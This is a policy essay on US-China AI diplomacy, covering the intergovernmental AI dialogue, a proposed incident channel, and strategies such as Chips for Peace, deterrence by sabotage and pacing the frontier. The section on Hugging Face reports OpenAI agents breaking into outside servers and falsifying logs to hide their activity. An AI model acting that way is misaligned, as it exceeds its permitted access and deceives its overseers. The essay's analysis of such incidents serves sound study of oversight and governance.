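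American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in November 2023, when Biden met Xi in California. Officials from the two governments held follow-up talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the talks "constructive", according to Xu and Yang (2024) in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*.

The United States and China seem to have wanted different things from their first intergovernmental meeting on AI. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets Beijing as having seen the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, rather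 like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted to manage particular security risks. In August 2024, China indicated that a second round would follow (the press release is in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). But the channel ended after the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it, according to Asia Society.

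In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, although Bucknall and colleagues say they did. A president could therefore make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system that analyses radar signals. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

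Trump's administration had to start again, and after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' statements on the summit as a whole. Both endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

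Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first details. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, by China's account, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

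### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Bucknall and colleagues consider testing one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, but exchanging general practices would be fairly safe because it is closer to sharing a protocol than to running a joint test.

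Six days later the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Trump and Xi met anyway on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of what Xi said. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the United States had not yet published its own account. The September wording in the table comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments.

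| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI risks, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" (Trump, at a press conference) | More communication and coordination to guard against safety risks |
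| Human control, Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military operations (Bessent, on television) | AI "always remains under human control" |

The difference in names is harmless, since both mean AI in general. The last row is more of a problem because Xi's phrase covers everything from chatbots to missiles and forbids nothing in particular, while Bessent described a specific military promise. No written statement contains that promise.

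Bessent also gave two versions of this promise in the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, they only have to be involved before a country launches a "major military operation", The Straits Times reported. If a general approved an offensive and then sent out a thousand drones that choose their own targets, that would break the first version but not the second.

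"Involved" is also a vague term. An officer might study each strike before approving it, or approve one every few seconds because the computer recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. He added that the Chinese army has sought AI because it wants to make decisions faster than its enemies.

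Trump announced guardrails on 20 November, one day after he rejected "globalist regulation" in his speech to foreign leaders, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between the two strongest countries. Such a deal would leave other countries under rules they had no part in making.

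Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Neither government has published a draft of the guardrails, and officials preparing for the summit have more pressing disputes to settle. China has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires in late November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

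### How would Washington have reported the Hugging Face attack?

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the incident channel still lacks. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

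Suppose the channel had already existed, and the agents had also broken into servers in China. For up to nine days, nobody could have told Beijing whose agents they were, because OpenAI did not know. VOA noted that the agents had also falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers and concluded that the American government was behind it. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A useful first message might therefore have to be sent before anyone is sure of the facts, perhaps saying only that an American company is investigating and that the government did not order the attack.

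Once OpenAI knew, it would have had to tell Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only part of such a system. California's SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report to state officials unless lives are in immediate danger, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August. The law probably would not have covered the attack anyway, since it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November 2025, but that rule was not written for cases in which a laboratory's own agents escape.

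Officials would then have had to decide whether the attack was serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack probably would not have qualified, and neither would an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health portal. Triolo's trigger would not cover the break-in either, because it happened in a third country.

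A low threshold for reporting would produce many messages about minor intrusions, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would exclude early warnings, since agents that break into a website one month could break into something more important the next. The governments could use two levels, so that technical staff exchange routine reports and leaders hear only about the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

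Deciding what to say in the message would be the hardest part. Chinese engineers would want to know which weaknesses the agents had used and whether any agents were still running, so that they could protect their own networks. But the same details could help the Chinese government attack American companies that had not yet fixed those weaknesses, and would reveal how capable an unreleased American model was. Washington could share the signs of intrusion that network operators should look for and withhold how the agents got in, at least until the fixes were ready.

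Even a complete message would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but an outside government can't easily tell them apart. Regular reports about small incidents might help, because Beijing could check them against what its own engineers had seen and learn how far to trust later reports.

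Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline opened in 1963, used teleprinters, and carried messages between leaders who controlled their own weapons. An AI channel would depend much more on companies and engineers, and Triolo expects it to need its own technical staff.

A channel for discussing AI incidents would also have to stay open during the crises it is meant for. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue based on lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Yet the maritime meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited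 Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, during that gap, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel run by engineers might be easier to keep open than one run by admirals, but only if neither government closes it in protest.

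### Work that includes other countries

Many countries already work together on the science of AI risk. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, began with an interim edition in May 2024. Thirty countries took part, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and the United Nations. The report summarises existing research, so contributors do not have to share secrets. It has also given rivals a common vocabulary. In another article, Tsinghua CISS uses the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole) to suggest topics for the talks with Washington. It proposes starting with misuse by criminals and other non-state groups.

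The Singapore Consensus of 2025 sets priorities for future research on assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. More than 100 scientists and officials, including people from American and Chinese institutions, agreed on these priorities at a conference in Singapore. They argued that rivals have reason to share some of this work, much as competing aircraft makers share information about safety. The agreement does not require anyone to fund or carry out the research.

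The network of national AI safety institutes does more practical work. Its members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, have run a joint trial of testing methods on software from Britain and Singapore. China is not a member, which keeps the sensitive tests among friendlier countries but also means that the two countries with the strongest AI industries do not learn to test models together.

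The United Nations is more inclusive but has less support from the US government. In 2025 its General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to publish regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. The United States voted against the panel's 40 members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. The panel can still do its work, but American officials are less likely to act on its findings.

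### Do these agreements have "nothing to do with competition"?

Bessent used this phrase about the promise to keep humans involved in military operations. If he meant that the promise doesn't decide who leads in AI, he has a point. Both countries could honour it while the United States kept the best models and China kept trying to catch up. As with the nuclear locks, each country also gains if the other's army doesn't start a war by mistake.

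But competition affects the promise too. It takes time for a human to really check a decision, and armies want AI partly to save time. If Chinese commanders suspected that American drones were choosing targets without approval, they would have a reason to let their own drones do the same. The same temptation to cut corners appears in the models of technology races, and the promise gives neither side a way to check on the other.

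Bessent credits the American lead for China's willingness to talk. If he is right, a narrower lead could make Beijing less willing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder, VOA reported. Both claims may be partly right, since a lead could make a rival willing to talk without making it willing to accept limits.

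McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) likewise expected the two governments to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving their core conflicts. Chinese experts are not much more ambitious. The one who warned about malfunctions calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow topics, such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. Although McGuire doubts the talks can go far, he thinks they could help each government understand the risks.

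These sceptics may be right for now, but hostility alone does not limit rivals to minor cooperation. The United States was sharing ideas about nuclear locks with Moscow around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations between them were far worse than US-China relations are today. What the two sides can share also depends on the technology and on whether both governments fear the same accident.

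The agreements so far seem to fit Bessent's description partly because the two governments have avoided anything that would affect the competition. They have promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect a data centre or test an unreleased model. American and British officials, by contrast, have tested such models together. This suggests that rivalry reduces joint safety work, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the United States and Britain have also worked together on intelligence for decades.

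Limits on what companies can train or release would be much harder to separate from competition. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan said Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Beijing can easily accept an incident channel on those terms because it gives up little. It would have less reason to accept a cap on the capability of new models if that left American companies permanently ahead.

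## Which strategies promise leadership, shared benefit and safety together?

In one of the best-known proposals of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to try to slow AI development together with China while keeping its controls on chips. The proposal would test how willing Beijing is to accept limits on AI.

His proposal belongs to one of five broad strategies for getting leadership, shared benefit and safety at once. Democracies could lead first and share later, or offer AI benefits in exchange for safety rules. Rivals could deter each other from trying to dominate. The United States could change what it means by leadership. Finally, rivals could agree to hold back together.

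### Lead first, then share

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out the first strategy. Democracies would secure their own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. They would then have military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot for countries that supported them. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest.

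Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes what coalition members would do. They would share chips freely with each other, coordinate their testing of frontier models and align their drug approvals so that new medicines spread faster. They would defend each other with AI-run cyberdefences and drones, and would have to renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs.

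This strategy needs all five steps of the argument to hold, and it needs step 1, that leading makes a country safer, in its ambitious form. Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and so on. He thinks a war between a nation with such a system and one three years behind might be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. But Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones, so the coalition would have to extend its lead a long way before its military threat worked. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic puts its hopes in computing power, where it says democracies have a substantial lead and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

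In *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner (2025) doubt that democracies can stay so far ahead. They argue that powerful AI takes scale and skill, that China already has the skilled engineers, and that export controls only delay its getting enough computing power. The leader also cannot count on pulling away by building bigger systems, they argue, because ten times the computing power brings much less than ten times the performance. Amodei could reply that a delay is enough. He expects AI of the kind he describes within a year or two if current trends continue, and in that case it matters a great deal who is ahead during those years.

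The coalition also has a safety problem, because a pathogen designed with a frontier model would spread to members and non-members alike. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system that excludes large parts of the world will struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but until then the coalition could not inspect the laboratories it had most reason to worry about, and denying them chips would give them a reason to keep inspectors out.

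*Machines of Loving Grace* and its successors also depend on a judgement about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* traces Amodei's alarm to China's autocratic government and high-tech surveillance state. These are good reasons to fear for Chinese citizens, but weaker evidence that China would use AI to dominate other countries. Amodei answers that AI could deepen repression and perhaps make it permanent, so it matters that the most powerful countries are democracies, whatever China intends abroad. This is a serious argument, but it supports strong protections against AI-powered repression everywhere, including in the United States, as much as it supports an American lead.

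### Chips for Peace

In the coalition strategy, sharing is a reward that the leaders hand out. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, makes it a duty. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who had worked at OpenAI, took his title from "Atoms for Peace", the speech in which President Eisenhower offered in 1953 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy under international rules. Members of his scheme would make three linked commitments:

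1. **Regulate at home.** Each government makes its frontier developers meet common standards, which cover only risks of global catastrophe. It finds those developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.
2. **Share the benefits.** The countries that gain most from AI pay for programmes in countries that would otherwise gain little.
3. **Control the supply.** Members jointly keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models away from countries that reject the rules.

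The commitments reinforce one another. Countries accept regulation because they share in the benefits, and supply controls stop outsiders from undercutting the regulated companies. The scheme depends on a lead in chips, which is more durable than the lead in models. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the only machines that could print them.

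O'Keefe does not expect governments to let an international body regulate their companies directly. A central organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would carry out inspections, and members would assess each other, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that cheated could be expelled and lose access to chips.

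Of the five steps, O'Keefe relies least on step 1, since nobody has to dominate anyone. He makes step 3, that the benefits reach the rest of the world, an obligation. He relies on common rules for step 5, that competition leaves room for safety, so that no member gains by being careless. Step 4 is the hardest, because chip controls have to restrain outsiders without holding back science in the countries the scheme is supposed to help.

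The form of the benefits decides whether members stay. Suppose membership brings a country AI services worth $50 million a year and costs it $20 million a year in inspections and lost business. If it leaves, it loses a net $30 million a year. But if the other members have built it a data centre worth the same $50 million a year, it can leave, keep the data centre and save the $20 million. O'Keefe sees this danger and wants benefits that countries cannot keep after leaving, such as subsidised access to models. But such benefits make a country dependent on whoever runs the model, since they can switch it off. Chips may be a reasonable compromise, because they age quickly and a country that left would have trouble replacing them.

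Two of O'Keefe's other worries have become more serious since 2024. He thought his plan would work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. The Trump administration now wants soldiers to have frontier models as soon as possible, and a government is less likely to hold its own army to strict standards than it is to hold a company to them. O'Keefe also warned that if China built its own chip industry, the plan would be much weaker unless China joined, but he left open whether China should join.

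### Deterrence by sabotage

Other writers think the great powers could restrain each other without joining anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) predict that if any state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang founded the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt chaired the commission whose 2021 report urged America to win the technology competition.

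A state that saw its rival close to superintelligence could begin with covert sabotage, perhaps by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and then to missiles aimed at data centres. Because states can foresee this escalation, it should deter them from starting such a project. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments discuss with each other what they would attack, prepare ways of disabling a project with limited force, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening the economy and the army through ordinary competition.

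Hendrycks and colleagues agree with advocates of racing that superintelligence would be decisive, but deny that anyone could get it safely. Steps 2 and 3, about science and its spread, matter little to their strategy. Step 5 is supposed to hold because a developer that rushes towards superintelligence risks an attack by rivals. Katzke and Futerman made the same prediction about rivals but saw it as a reason to agree on restraint, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the threat of attack dependable.

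For that, each side must be able to see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

- Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials.
- A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do.
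- A dozen or more American laboratories, some with many sites, are working on frontier models, so there is a lot to watch.
- A spy who learns how close a rival is may also learn how to catch up.

Some invented figures show how serious this is. Suppose that a rival makes a real bid for superintelligence in one year out of 100, and that a very good intelligence service would detect 90 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. In 10,000 years there would be 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. If a government attacked at every alarm, about 85 per cent of its attacks would be responses to false alarms. It could wait for more evidence, but waiting could be fatal if superintelligence really is decisive.

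*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that superpowers would in any case threaten a rival that tried to turn an AI lead into permanent dominance, so the only choice is whether to add stabilising measures. This is a good argument for measures such as crisis channels and remote data centres, but a weaker one for expecting the standoff to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers might protect their projects so well against cyberattacks and other sabotage that governments would be left with only the most dangerous threat, missile strikes.

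### A different idea of leadership

Hendrycks and colleagues fear what happens when somebody wins the AI race, but Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare) that it has no finish line and that moving faster often helps the other side. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Rivals also copy directly. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers in more than 16 million exchanges and train on them.

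The West has kept its lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades because both depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that nobody can download. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a government wanting a lasting lead in AI should look to chips, data centres and electricity, and should otherwise regulate AI as it does drugs or cars, weighing each rule's benefits against its costs. They want America to lead by offering AI that is useful, reliable and safe as well as capable. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, takes nearly the opposite view, saying that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

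Brundage and Werner's version, from April 2025, adds a deal with China. The United States would go on competing but would reassure China's leaders that it did not mean to use AI to bring down the Communist Party. Brundage and Werner fear that if those leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, move up plans to invade Taiwan or build an enormous data centre faster than America could match. The two countries would agree on guardrails and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. America would also do security work that helps everyone, such as fixing weaknesses in open-source software, which would make the third step true in a small way without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

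Redefining leadership relies only on the modest version of step 1, that better AI helps a country defend itself and avoid surprises. The strategy's weakness is that a country cannot change its rival's abilities by changing its own goals. If China had far better cyber weapons, a reputation for reliable products would not protect the American power grid. Arbel and Tokson can answer that they still count capability as part of leadership and think American superiority has some value. But then they need a way to choose between goals when they conflict, for example when three more months of testing would let a rival catch up. Their answer is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but that requires estimating the value of a three-month lead, which is what the two sides disagree about.

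They also concede that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a lasting one, although they expect diminishing returns and hardware shortages to prevent this. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, this exception deserves more weight than they gave it in May, though they would add that the worst response is to rush into self-improvement before anyone can control the result.

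Finally, customers may not pay for safety. Arbel and Tokson note that people also choose models for cost and speed, which gives Chinese companies an opening. Cheap Chinese open-weight models have spread widely for this reason. American companies would need either customers who care about safety or laws that require it.

### Joint restraint

The most demanding strategy is for rivals to hold back together. In its strongest form, a single international project would replace the national ones. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This gives up step 1 in the national sense, since no country would lead, but keeps the hope of faster science for everyone. Members would find it easier to check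 on each other if their engineers worked in the same building.

The United States tried something similar with nuclear energy. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States offered to give up its bombs once inspections and controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The plan failed, largely because each side would have had to trust the other during the transition. An AI project would face the same problem, since American companies would have to hand over their best models before anyone knew whether China had stopped its own work. A member that later quit could also keep everything its engineers had learned.

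Most proposals in 2026 have instead been for a slower pace. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress has since recommended that Washington and Beijing use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on very rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. In the same report it urges Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America, so its researchers evidently consider pacing and leading compatible.

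Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea in September. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things changed his mind: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

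1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do with resident supervisors. They check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law would stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

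In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. His position is unusual because he keeps step 1 but denies that step 5 currently holds, since he thinks competition is moving too fast for safety work to keep up.

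Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he needs China to slow down too. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and develop at half speed for two years, making one year's progress. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they make two years' progress and finish six months ahead. They might slow down anyway, because they learn so much from American models. Arbel and Tokson's point about knowledge leaking is therefore somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to go slower, but nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on following American companies.

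Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal, so a slowdown could protect its position. The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but that its lead also pushes them to develop AI faster. Amodei admits this tension and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The law he proposes is a better reply to both critics, because its evaluators and speed limits would bind Anthropic whatever people think of its motives.

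Even a good law would need a measurable limit. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing AI development to pausing it. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capability, but developers could offset it with better algorithms. Trump has also already refused to slow AI development.

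### What each strategy assumes

| Strategy | Size of the lead | Rival's response | Verification | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Large enough for military superiority | Gives up once isolated | Coordination among members, with no access to outsiders | A reward for joining |
| Chips for Peace | A lead in chip supply that outsiders cannot soon match | Joins, or does without advanced chips | Inspectors, reviews by other members, intelligence | A duty of the countries that gain most |
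| Deterrence by sabotage | No state can safely reach a decisive one | Spies, threatens and, if necessary, attacks | Mostly espionage | Plays little part |
| Redefined leadership | Modest and probably temporary | Keeps competing but may agree on shared dangers | Tracking of computing power, for the deal with China | Safer products and security fixes for all |
| Pacing | Kept, because others slow down too | Slows down if it can check on others | Evaluators inside companies; methods between states still to be developed | AI's usual benefits, somewhat later |
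| Joint project | None for any one country | Joins and stops its own work | Shared staff, plus checks for secret projects | Divided among members |

Of these strategies, the coalition of democracies depends most on the lead, while pacing and the joint project depend most on verification. Redefined leadership depends least on either, so it is the easiest to start, but it would also help least if one country gained a decisive advantage.

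### How China and other countries see them

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, attacked Amodei's September plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from the governance of AI. That is propaganda, but it has some basis in the plan. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chips for China and stronger measures against the theft and copying of American models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explained. A Chinese official could reasonably read these proposals together as a request that China stay behind.

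*Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) describes a disagreement among senior Chinese figures over whether to restrain AI development. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance, had given the same warning. The science minister, Yin Hejun, and Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left Los Angeles for Beijing, opposed restraint. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, thought the cautious side was winning. His evidence is two years old, but it suggests that an American offer could strengthen one group of Chinese advisers or the other.

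That is an argument for Brundage and Werner's reassurance and for some kind of pacing, and against the coalition, whose stated aim is to leave China no good alternative to giving in. Brakel also expects that China and Russia would use force rather than accept permanent American dominance, and the deterrence strategy includes the same prediction.

Critics outside the United States and China object more to being excluded than to American leadership itself. The Tokyo-based Toda Peace Institute would be inside any coalition of democracies, but still considers the coalition's design too narrow. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that early concern about anyone misusing AI became concern about China in particular. Washington then imposed sweeping export controls in 2022 that reached far beyond its borders. In its subtitle, the article predicts "no winners, many losers" from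 the race.

O'Keefe takes such complaints more seriously than the other American authors. He accepts that some developing countries feel let down by the nuclear programmes he takes as a model, and he wants recipient countries to say which benefits they would value. He also expects his plan to compete with Chinese offers that have fewer conditions. Indonesia, for example, has signed up to China's new AI cooperation organisation. It may see no reason to choose a side if it can both take Chinese training places and rent American models.

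### Which strategies fit together?

Chips for Peace and redefined leadership combine well. If America led by having the safest and most reliable AI, other countries would have more reason to adopt its standards, and the common rules would protect careful American companies from careless foreign competitors. Arbel and Tokson's evidence that a lead lasts longest in chip-making also supports O'Keefe's decision to base his plan on chips.

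Deterrence could help enforce joint restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping frontier development, wrote in 2023 that countries in an international agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, cites this in *Refining MAIM* and points out that such threats work only if others can detect dangerous progress early and stop it by attacking. An agreement would make detection easier, since it could require countries to declare their data centres and admit inspectors. Without one, each government would have to guess which activities would lead its rival to attack.

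But deterrence conflicts with the coalition of democracies. Amodei's coalition seeks military superiority through AI, which is the kind of project Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. The two strategies also conflict on security, because Amodei and O'Keefe want companies to protect their models from foreign spies, while deterrence works only if foreign spies can see what companies are doing and, if necessary, interfere. Governments could perhaps guard the model weights closely while letting inspectors count chips and measure electricity use. A rival could then estimate the size of a project without being able to steal the model, but could still miss a new algorithm.

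The hardest combination is restricting a country's access to chips while offering it a share of the benefits. Under the American rule of November 2026, a Brazilian company needs a licence for advanced chips, but an American company in Brazil usually does not. Brazilians still benefit from being able to rent American AI, but they have less chance to build their own capacity. A Brazilian minister might conclude that by "shared benefits" Washington means selling AI services to Brazil.

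O'Keefe's plan suggests a better arrangement, in which countries earn easier access to chips by adopting common safety standards and admitting inspectors. The November rule depends mainly on where a company is based and whom it serves, so a Brazilian developer gains little from being careful. If Brazil could get the same exemption as American companies by meeting a published standard, the restriction would give it a reason to meet that standard.

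The conflict is harder to resolve with China. Chip controls could make a joint slowdown easier to police, because a country with fewer chips would need longer to catch up in secret. They also make China less likely to agree to one, since a slowdown would preserve its disadvantage. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for verified restraint, just as easier terms for Brazil would reward careful development there. But it could not easily get the chips back if China broke the agreement, and the Chinese army could use them in the meantime. Amodei, who wants both the controls and the slowdown, has so far offered China mainly the benefit of a less dangerous world. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments begin with shared definitions of urgent safety concerns and joint access to research.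 Neither step requires sending China any chips, but China will eventually want to know what it gains by slowing down.
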